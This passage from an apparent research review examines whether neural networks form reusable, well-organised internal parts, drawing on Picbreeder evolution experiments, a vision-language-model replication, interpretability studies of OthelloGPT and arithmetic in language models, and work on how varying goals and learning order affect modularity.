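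These figures may understate the effect of selection. The random networks inherited their parent's structure, so the comparison measures only what changed between one published picture and the next, and small gains could add up over a long lineage. Wiring also doesn't always reflect function, since some networks whose wiring scored low still had well-separated controls.

The lineages are more revealing. NEAT gives each connection a permanent number, so the researchers could follow one through the generations. One connection affected only the keyhole in a picture of a doorknob. After 61 generations, it affected only the size of the object in the spotlight picture, and 35 generations later, only the man in "Man Standing Silhouette". A unit that drew a rough face in "Ghost Face Spooky" also survived in many later faces. A picture can therefore inherit part of its organisation from ancestors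 that looked nothing like it. The skull's symmetry, for example, first appeared in such ancestors.

Huizinga and colleagues argue that open-ended selection favours parts that change as a whole. If the goal is to match a fixed picture, a mutation that brings a few pixels closer to it counts as progress, so a network accumulates small local patches. People looking for something new are more likely to choose an image in which a whole feature, such as a keyhole, has grown.

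The researchers also cite a simple 2008 model by Draghi and Wagner in which two vectors had to add up to a target point. Mutations often changed the vectors' lengths but rarely their directions. The angle between the vectors ended up arbitrary when the target stayed still, but evolved to nearly 90 degrees when the target moved often. At that angle, changes in length alone could quickly reach any new target. This suggests that changing goals can favour orthogonal controls without human taste being involved, at least in a very small system.

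However, Huizinga and colleagues noted that no study of automated open-ended search had yet explicitly reported canalization, including studies of novelty search, which rewards results for differing from earlier ones, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best result of each of many kinds. Perhaps nobody had looked for it, or perhaps the people on Picbreeder contributed something these algorithms lack.

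### The same algorithm with a fixed target

Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to try to recreate six pictures from Picbreeder. They ran the same software with the same settings wherever possible, but replaced the visitors' choices with an automatic score for resemblance to the target picture. NEAT had already produced all six pictures on Picbreeder, so a failure would not mean that it was unable to produce them.

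NEAT reproduced the simpler pictures, but with much larger networks than the originals, and it failed to reproduce the more complex ones. Woolley and Stanley suggest that the score rewarded piecemeal improvements, so the early ways of building the picture left out its main regularities.

This experiment is better evidence about the role of a fixed objective than the skull comparison, because it keeps the algorithm, the unit functions and the small starting networks the same. Kumar and colleagues conclude from it that the open-ended style of search may matter more than NEAT. But network size is an indirect measure of organisation, because extra units may be redundant copies, as in a fractured network, or may do separate jobs.

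The experiment also changed two things at once by adding a target and removing the people. Asking people to breed copies of a given picture would help separate their effects. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors who set out to breed a particular thing, such as a flower or a butterfly, tended to fail, while beginners with no plan often found appealing pictures within 10 to 30 generations. This suggests that a goal hinders people as well as algorithms, though the evidence concerns the pictures visitors found rather than the networks that produced them.

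### Replacing people with vision-language models

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing the human users with vision-language models (VLMs), which can interpret both images and text. They did not add a target picture. At the start of a session, a VLM agent saw 100 pictures from a shared archive and either picked one to breed from or started from scratch. It then chose parents from sets of 15 pictures for 20 generations, close to the human average of 22, and published one result. Other instances of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings affected which pictures later agents saw. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated each setting six times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

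*The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, which did much of the work, describes a search with no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But the agents' instructions gave them a broad goal, to evolve pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", which the original site never required of its visitors.

The researchers compared the archives on four measures: how closely the best pictures match 1,824 everyday objects, how varied the pictures look, how varied their computer-written captions are, and how balanced the family tree is. Balance is low if most pictures descend from a few favourites.

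| Who chose the pictures | Match to objects | Visual variety | Caption variety | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| VLM, standard setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| VLM with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

In the standard setting, the agents found recognisable objects nearly as well as people did, but their archives were hardly more varied than those bred at random. They kept returning to the same parents and often published dozens of near-copies of one picture. They also seemed to take smaller steps from one subject to the next. One human lineage reached a car through a face, an eye and a frog, while the agents reached a similar car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

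Giving the agents different personalities, such as a love of fractals or a search for the colour of lemon rind, brought the variety close to the human level. But with 1,000 personalities, between 10% and 20% of the archive was noise, busy patterns that nobody could interpret.

Earle and colleagues then examined the network behind one skull from a run with a smaller Gemini model. They added values between −1 and 1 to each weight in turn. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, which was not true of the skull trained by gradient descent. But they found no weight with an effect as clean as opening the mouth or closing an eye. Sakana AI describes this skull's network as less fractured than the trained one but less cleanly separated than the one people bred.

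Kumar and colleagues chose sweeps to show each network at its best, while Earle and colleagues showed sweeps of the weights that changed the picture most. The second method is a harder test of smoothness, but it could leave out a weight that affects only a small area, such as one eye.

The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which Earle and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' skull is cruder than the human one. It also came from NEAT rather than from gradient descent on a fixed network, so its smoothness could come from NEAT, regardless of what guides the choices. Sweeping the weights of the networks that the researchers bred by random choice would help test this.

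### Which ingredient was responsible?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Target picture | What guided the search | Small start and sparse wiring | Mixed unit functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder | No | People | Yes | Yes | Often well organised |
| VLM replication | No | VLMs | Yes | Yes | Smooth sweeps, few clean controls |
| NEAT with targets | Yes | Resemblance score | Yes | Yes | Larger networks, or failure |
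| Gradient descent | Yes | Pixel error | No | Yes | Fractured |
| Gradient descent, ReLU | Yes | Pixel error | No | No | Fractured |

The special activation functions are not enough to produce organised networks. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw the skull had the same functions as the evolved one, and its representation was still fractured. None of these experiments bred pictures from ReLU units, so the special functions may still be necessary. A Gaussian unit can make a whole picture symmetrical in one step, so a chance mutation may find symmetry much more easily when such units are available.

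Growing from a small network is not enough either, at least to keep a network compact, because the networks that Woolley and Stanley evolved towards fixed targets grew in the same way and did not stay compact. But it probably helps. A network with one hidden unit can draw only simple patterns, and Kumar and colleagues think this partly explains why visitors found basic principles such as symmetry so early. To test whether starting small is necessary, someone would have to let people breed pictures from networks that start large.

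Sparse wiring is harder to rule out. The networks in the skull comparison had the same layers, but most of the connections between layers did nothing in the evolved network, while gradient descent could use all of them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) retrained a network but kept the evolved wiring, and some of its hidden units became symmetrical. The wiring may therefore account for part of the difference.

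Human taste may also matter. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to find symmetry and regularity attractive, so visitors may have favoured pictures that happened to come from organised networks. The VLM replication only partly removes this influence, because VLMs are trained on pictures and text made by people, and many of the familiar objects used as targets are symmetrical. Taste explains a symmetrical skull more easily than an apple whose stem can move independently of the rest, although visitors may also have liked parents whose features changed one at a time in their offspring.

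The main evidence for open-ended search itself is that NEAT produced larger networks when it had a target. The smooth sweeps of the agents' skull are also consistent with an effect of open-ended search, but no experiment has changed only the objective and then examined the hidden units. Open-ended search is therefore a plausible contributor to Picbreeder's organised networks, but these studies do not establish it as the cause. The four main studies also come from overlapping teams, with Stanley a co-author of three and Kumar of two.

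### Can one picture stand in for a large network?

Another objection is that training a network on one picture does little to make it learn how the picture could vary. One picture of a skull does not show that the mouth can open or that each eye can close on its own. As with the non-identifiable factors described earlier, the data alone cannot determine which set of controls people would prefer.

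Picbreeder visitors guided the skull's evolution with their choices, giving the search information that gradient descent never received. With 15 pictures in each generation, they would have seen about 1,100 pictures over the skull's 74 generations, and their choices depended on how those pictures differed. This guidance makes it less surprising than Kumar and colleagues suggest that the evolved network separated its parts without extensive examples of mouths opening or eyes closing. The comparison with gradient descent would be fairer if the trained network also learned from the skull's ancestors or their rejected siblings.

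Kumar and colleagues anticipate the objection that drawing one image is nothing like what a large model does. They reply that the image corresponds to a large model's entire behaviour rather than to a single output, because each pixel's position is a separate input and its colour is the correct output. The network trained to draw the skull produces the right colour for every pixel and is still disorganised inside. This one example is enough to prove that perfect performance does not guarantee good organisation, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in networks that learn from varied data.

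More data could change the result. Kumar and colleagues propose, as future work, training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight. At some point, representing symmetry once might become more efficient than learning both sides of every skull separately. Or the network might accumulate more fractured pieces while its error keeps falling. The many-task results described earlier give some reason for optimism, but most concern how a network encodes its inputs, not whether it reuses the same mechanism.

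Some critics also argue that a tangled network may be well organised in a way that people cannot see. Stanley told The Jim Rutt Show that this is implausible, because modular parts are so useful in engineering and evolution. A direct test would be to retrain both skull networks on a new face and compare how quickly they learn it. Kumar and colleagues predict that the evolved network would learn faster, but they measured how each network responds to changed weights, not how fast it learns. Stanley also accepted that researchers need more evidence to say how far large models have the same problem, though he would bet that they do.

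## Do large language models reuse one mechanism or keep many partial ones?

A large language model learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text from the tokens before it. This single objective covers a very large number of tasks. The model has to add to continue "36+59=" correctly, and it has to find an antonym to continue "The opposite of small is", which may also appear in French or Chinese. It might use one circuit for all addition, or separate addition circuits for accounts and dates.

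Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token with thousands of units. A common way to test what one of these components does is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the component's activity from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes.

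### One board, hundreds of local rules

The board game Othello is a useful test case because its rules are known exactly. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights, trained on sequences of random legal moves. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board, but it predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

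Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, review what earlier researchers found inside the network. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were less than 80% accurate. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer four onwards. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can combine the two. Shifting the network's activity along the probes' directions changed the moves it predicted, so the network uses this map of the board.

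The network computes the map in a less orderly way. One early unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. Discs on occupied squares aren't always trapped, so other units must sometimes correct this rule of thumb.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting each unit with a decision tree that predicts its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for each of 913 units, out of 2,048. Many of these units detect patterns that make a particular move legal.

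For each square, the researchers then chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, and switched off the units that respond to the first. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first pattern, but in only 8% of positions with the second. The network therefore has partly separate detectors for different cases of the same rule. It must also have other mechanisms, because even with the first pattern the probability usually stayed above a tenth of its original value.

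Kumar and colleagues regard such findings as evidence of a fractured entangled representation, because a general rule would apply anywhere on the board. But OthelloGPT's architecture may require many copies of even a general rule. A person can apply one rule to each square in turn, while OthelloGPT has only eight layers in which to check the whole board. Unlike a convolutional network, it also doesn't apply the same weights to every square.

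### Two games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of games with different rules, using 20 million sequences from each game. One pair combined classic Othello with a variant in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In the network trained on this pair, probes fitted to one game could be used to edit the internal board representation in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes. This suggests that the network largely shared one board representation between the games instead of keeping two separate ones.

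The same opening moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers traced how the network handles this to a small circuit consisting of the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP in layer 5. Before any move had revealed which game was being played, moves legal only in the classic game received 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in just one game. Pushing the circuit's activity in one direction raised this share to 68%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered it to 1%.

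Disabling the circuit barely affected ordinary performance, so the circuit would be hard to detect from an average score. The total probability of legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

Another variant kept the classic rules but scrambled the move names. The two games' board directions were almost unrelated (cosine similarity 0.03), but a rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared abstract structure, but two copies of the board stored along different directions would give the same result. This is therefore weaker evidence of a reusable part than the edits that worked across games. All the networks also had the same size and random seed.

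### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that affected the answers. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. Only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, are needed for high performance.

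Most of these units follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one unit responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other units respond to properties such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but the units' small contributions add up to make it the most likely answer. The researchers could assign 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule.

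Switching off all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The drop was limited partly because several rules support each answer. About 45% of the important units for each operation were unique to that operation, and the rest also served at least one other.

These results depend on categories that the researchers defined from patterns of activity. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more unified account of three mid-sized models. They found that the models store numbers along a generalised helix, a curve that can encode a number's size as distance along its length and a repeating property, such as the last digit, as an angle. They propose that the models add by combining these angles, much as moving a clock's hand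 nine hours forward from 6 gives 3. Interventions showed that the helix matters for addition and subtraction, and it also plays a part in multiplication and division.

The two accounts may be compatible, because a unit that responds to even numbers or to a range of results could be taking its input from the helix. Nikankin and colleagues similarly consider the repeating features reported in earlier work on addition to be only part of the mechanism.

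### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced an addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, which resemble units but are rarely active and often easier to interpret. They then traced how the features affected one another and tested the main links by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths:

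1. **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates one for sums ending in 5.
3. **Combination.** The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives this answer.

When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its output described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the mechanism it had used.

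One path approximates the size of the sum and the other finds its last digit, so this division is closer to factoring than to fracture, although Kumar and colleagues cite the approximate path as another example of a heuristic replacing a proper algorithm. The feature for 6 and 9 cannot add 7 and 8, so the model needs a table of such features instead of one general adder, which is stronger evidence of fragmentation.

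### The same part in different contexts

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without explicit arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. It also helps predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

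This is direct evidence of reuse, and it counts against Kumar and colleagues' worry that a network might use separate arithmetic modules for calculus and physics. But the evidence covers one feature in selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present cases where it succeeded.

The researchers also prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. Similar swaps changed "small" to "hot" or changed the language of the answer. The model therefore represented the operation, the word and the language largely separately.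 However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed, and only 10 of the 27 features were among the most influential in all three languages.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found a shared step in Google's Gemma 2 family of models. The researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter version lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," where the next item should be Beijing. The prompt never mentions the countries that link the cities to their capitals.

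To find where the model represents the country, the researchers copied activity from prompts that matched universities with telephone codes into prompts that matched cities with capitals. Replacing the activity of just two attention heads often made the model favour the capital of the other prompt's country. That capital usually started hundreds or thousands of places down the list of likely answers, but it reached the top ten in at least 73% of cases and first place in more than 40%. The two heads therefore represented the country in a form that worked for different questions.

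A model can also use a shortcut alongside a shared step. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Training can encourage reuse if a suitable part already exists. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes inserting a network trained on addition into a larger, untrained one. After the combined network learned both addition and subtraction, it used the addition circuits extensively for both. This shows that a network can adapt an existing part to a new function, but not that it would have developed a shared one if it had learned both tasks from scratch.

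### What linear directions establish

The linear representation hypothesis is that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in their activity. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites supporting evidence, including directions for places and historical dates. It also describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models that produce the same probabilities or in none.

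*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two representations count as the same whenever a reversible linear change turns one into the other, then the direct, rotated and skewed codes from the start of the report are all the same. If only rotations are allowed, the skewed code differs from the other two, and if only reordering the units is allowed, all three differ.

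None of these versions requires a unified mechanism. OthelloGPT's board is linear, but hundreds of local rules help compute and use it.

### Data with independent hidden factors

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether next-token prediction separates factors that are independent by design. They ran five hidden processes in parallel, each producing one symbol per step, and encoded each combination of five symbols as one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the tokens, with no sign that each one had five parts.

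To predict the next token, the network has to estimate the current state of each process. It could store the probability of every combination of states or, if the processes are independent, store separate probabilities for each process. For two independent hidden switches, each either on or off, the first method takes three numbers, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. The second takes two, the chance that each switch is on. For the five processes in the experiment, the first method needs 242 numbers and the second only 10.

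After training, 11 directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activity, down from about 100. A full joint representation would have needed 135. The directions for different processes were also nearly orthogonal. The main network was 120 numbers wide, too narrow to hold the full joint representation, but a network 480 wide gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Nobody can tell which tokens are random, and a random token reveals nothing about any of the five processes, so the best estimates of the processes are no longer independent and the factored method loses useful information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded to recover the lost information, but with little noise they stayed close to the factored form.

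Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, and offer this as a reason for optimism in reply to Kumar and colleagues. Their result is good evidence that prediction alone can produce a disentangled representation. But they measured activity, not mechanisms. Three of the five processes were of the same type, so a unified network might have used some of the same mechanisms to track all three, but the experiment did not test this. Factors in ordinary text are also rarely as independent as those in the experiment.

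### Why mixed units need not mean mixed functions

Most units in a language model respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. This works because only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

For example, two units can store three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
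- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, a later unit multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the readings are correct, with 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the code is reliable as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

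The first unit responds to all three concepts, so it is confusing to study alone. But each concept still has a single direction, and every circuit that uses A can read it from that direction. The functions that use the concepts can therefore be unified even though the units are mixed. Conversely, many of OthelloGPT's pattern detectors follow rules that a person can read, but together they split up one general rule.

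The example shows that a shortage of units is enough to make superposition useful. Superposition and mixed units therefore need not come from fractured, entangled circuits, though Kumar and colleagues suggest they probably do. Interference between A and B is a mild form of entanglement, but it matters only when A and B occur together.

### Does scale merge separate mechanisms?

Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of fracture in the behavior of older models. In all three trials, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 answered correctly. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

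These examples are out of date, and they were never conclusive. A model with a single adder could still fail on the animals if an earlier step passed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4's success also doesn't show that separate adders had merged. The model could have another rule that covers animals and still be fractured despite its correct output, like the skull network trained by gradient descent.

The hope that more training merges mechanisms draws on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *Are UFOs Real?* gives an example using division modulo 97, arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. A small transformer reached 99% accuracy on its training problems in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

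In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the regular structure behind the general solution grows gradually inside the network during the long plateau. They suggested that a final clean-up phase then removes the memorised solutions. If something similar happened in language models, a collection of special rules could eventually be replaced by one general mechanism.

But researchers have mostly studied grokking in small networks that learn a single, closed set of problems. Grokking depends on the amount of data and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, although it can occur without that penalty. An extra loss term learned by a second network can also speed it up. Nobody knows how often grokking happens in a model that is learning thousands of skills at once. The order can also be reversed, as in the experiment with noisy tokens, where the networks found the simple factored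 form first and moved away from it later.

In the arithmetic study, Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B by examining copies of the model saved from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000, the end of training. The final set of rules built up gradually. At every stage, switching off the 25 most relevant units in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so they saw no sign of a different mechanism taking over. They also found similar sets of rules in the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.

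Other comparisons found clearer or more widely shared mechanisms in larger models. The circuit that identifies countries in the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 was weaker and noisier in the 2-billion-weight version. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that were active on translations of the same paragraphs, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

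Greater size therefore seems to increase the sharing of some concepts, but it does not necessarily replace collections of rules with one algorithm. The language models whose internals these studies examined are all at least two years old, and the comparisons between sizes cover only a few functions.

### Which measurements would decide between the readings?

The same findings support an optimistic and a sceptical reading:

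| Finding | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules for Othello and arithmetic | Parallel computation requires many small checks | The network has not found the general rule |
| One feature for 6 and 9 in many contexts | Different tasks share parts | The example comes from a selected set of successes |
| More multilingual features in a larger model | Scale merges mechanisms | Common concepts merge, while rare ones stay fragmented |
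| Separate directions for hidden factors | Training favours factoring | Duplicated circuits can produce the same tidy activity |
| Old errors disappear in newer models | One mechanism now handles every case | New rules cover the old gaps |

The sceptical view is hardest to rule out where data are scarce. Kumar and colleagues accept that a great deal of data might unify a common skill such as addition, but they expect fracture to be worst where there are few examples, as with new scientific ideas and new kinds of art.

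Interventions across contexts would be more informative than further tests of performance. A researcher could find the units that add in one kind of text, disable them, and test addition in many other kinds, including rare ones. Addition should fail everywhere if the mechanism is unified, but mostly in the original context if it is fractured. If the mechanism is also well factored, unrelated skills should survive. Backup mechanisms could hide the damage, so the test should also replace the units' activity with their activity during a different sum and check whether the answer changes to match in every context.

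Another test would teach a model something new in one context and look for it in others, as Park did by introducing new cities to a trained network. If a model uses the same mechanism for arithmetic in accounts and in dates, then learning a better way to add numbers in accounts should also improve its calculations with dates.

To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need to repeat these tests on models of several sizes trained on the same data, and at several stages of training. They would also need to choose the functions in advance and report the cases where their tools find nothing, because successful examples alone cannot show how common reuse is.

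## Which goals and orders of learning favour reusable parts?

Training on a single fixed goal does not favour separate parts if tangled networks score just as well. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that a goal that keeps changing does favour them if its sub-problems stay the same. A network that solves each sub-problem in a separate group of units can adapt to a new goal by changing only how it combines the groups. They called such goals modularly varying and offered them as a reason why so many biological networks are modular.

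### Changing only the last step

One of their experiments evolved logic circuits. As Chen and Murata (2020) explain in *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, the goal alternated between two formulas:

- (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

Each letter is an input that is true or false, and X XOR Y is true if exactly one of X and Y is true. Switching formulas changes the right answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but a circuit that computes the two XORs separately has to change only its last step. Kashtan and Alon built their circuits from NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true. Each XOR takes four of these gates, and the last step takes two for AND or three for OR.

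A genetic algorithm changed the circuits at random and kept the better ones. The circuits had no clear modules when the goal was fixed, but when the goals alternated, they had a module for each XOR and adapted quickly after every switch. Kashtan and Alon reported the same effect in small neural networks that detected patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side.

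For changing goals to produce modules, the changes have to preserve the sub-problems. According to the 2012 review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, goals that changed at random did not produce modules, and they sped up evolution less than modularly varying goals did. Modularity also declined once the goals stopped varying.

Whether a network keeps its inputs separate can depend on which goals it is given, not only on how many. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The network could copy each input to the matching output, or it could set both outputs to the average of the inputs. If it must also turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), only copying works. But if the second goal is instead to turn (1, −1) into (3, 1), the first output must be 2 × first input − second input, which mixes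 the inputs. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues solved a simple mathematical model of modularly varying goals and used it to suggest why such goals also speed up evolution.

### Do the goals have to alternate?

In the two-input example, it makes no difference whether the goals come in turn or together. Results from simulated gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, are similar. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) selected networks that could produce one pattern of active genes, then required a second, partly overlapping pattern as well. Modules evolved even though the goals never alternated. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, requiring a second pattern raised average modularity by about 2.6 standard deviations,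 and the effect was larger in networks with fewer connections.

Selection still fluctuated by chance in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, because each test started the network from a random sample of disturbed states. *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (2021) removed this fluctuation by scoring each network on the full distribution of disturbances. The results indicated that the modules arose from the distribution, not from the fluctuation.

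Alternating goals can also fail to produce modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites kept changing each other's targets. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the genes were involved in the contest. The networks could still produce new responses because they had become very sensitive to mutation. Fast adaptation therefore doesn't prove that a network has separate parts, since a non-modular network might be only a few mutations away from each response it needs.

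The retina results are mixed too. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that alternating goals made networks more modular, but that the effect was weak when the goals changed slowly. Penalising connections produced similar modularity with an unchanging goal. An informal attempt to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment, with a simpler way of choosing parents, produced no modules under a wide range of settings. Repeated switching between the same two goals may favour networks tuned to that one switch. A long series of goals that share sub-problems but never repeat would prevent this, but might make learning too hard.

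### Alternating goals under gradient descent

Chen and Murata applied the idea to a network trained by gradient descent on 50,000 small photographs. The network learned to recognise aeroplanes for a set number of passes through the data, then ships for the same number, and so on. After 600 passes, it needed only a few more to reach 96.5% accuracy on aeroplanes. A network trained only on ships took much longer to learn to recognise aeroplanes. But networks with a fixed goal reached higher final accuracy, above 98%, and alternation slowed relearning when there were more than six goals and long gaps between switches.

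This comparison does not show that alternation produced reusable parts. The alternating network had already practised on aeroplanes, while the other had never learned to recognise them, so a difference in speed is unsurprising. Chen and Murata also acknowledge that the goals shared no clear sub-problems beyond general features such as edges and curves.

The evidence about the network's structure is indirect. After removing unimportant connections, Chen and Murata found that certain four-unit wiring patterns were unusually common, which they took as a sign of modularity. The *2021 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* on Chen's project, in the KAKEN database of Japanese research grants, describes the resulting networks as highly modular. But a network can have many such patterns without having separate mechanisms for separate functions.

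Measures of single units can also miss modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, most units contributed about equally to two tasks with no computations in common, so the network seemed to have no modules. But the network used different sets of directions in its activity for the two tasks, and each set mattered mainly for its own task. A low modularity score for wiring or single units is therefore weak evidence that varying the goals has failed to produce modules.

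### Does it matter what a network learns first?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the order in which a network learns concepts is fundamental to its final representation. Among the ancestors of Picbreeder's skull image, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and a rough face with eyes and a mouth also preceded it. Later pictures inherited these features, whereas a network trained by gradient descent directly on the finished picture learned each side separately. Repairing this later would mean merging two mechanisms that do the same job, which Kumar and colleagues expect to take a lot of computation, if it is possible at all.

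They see a similar danger for language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus during the same period. Calculus requires arithmetic, but early in training the model's arithmetic is too poor to build on. Training may therefore produce separate makeshift arithmetic rules for calculus and for every other field that uses numbers. Children avoid this because schools teach arithmetic first, and most children would find calculus too boring or baffling to absorb while they are learning to count.

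However, a network may learn things at different times even if they appear together in the data. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on noisy tokens first learned a simple factored representation and added the complications later. The Picbreeder comparison does not isolate the effect of order. A direct test would use gradient descent to train one network on the skull's ancestors in their original order, and others on the same pictures in shuffled or reversed order.

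Experiments give the argument mixed support. In the work on verified circuits described earlier, a network reused a ready-made addition circuit for subtraction, as the argument predicts. In Park's experiment, contrary to the argument, the network often failed to fit new cities into its existing map. Learning one thing before another helps only if later training builds on the earlier part instead of bypassing it.

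The lasting effects of early training are not always good. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures, then sharp ones. If the blurred stage lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered, even with much more training. Starting with upside-down pictures did much less lasting harm. Blurred pictures are simpler than sharp ones, so starting with simple material is not enough. Symmetry helped the skull because the finished picture was still symmetrical, whereas features suited to blurred pictures leave out fine detail that a classifier of sharp pictures can use.

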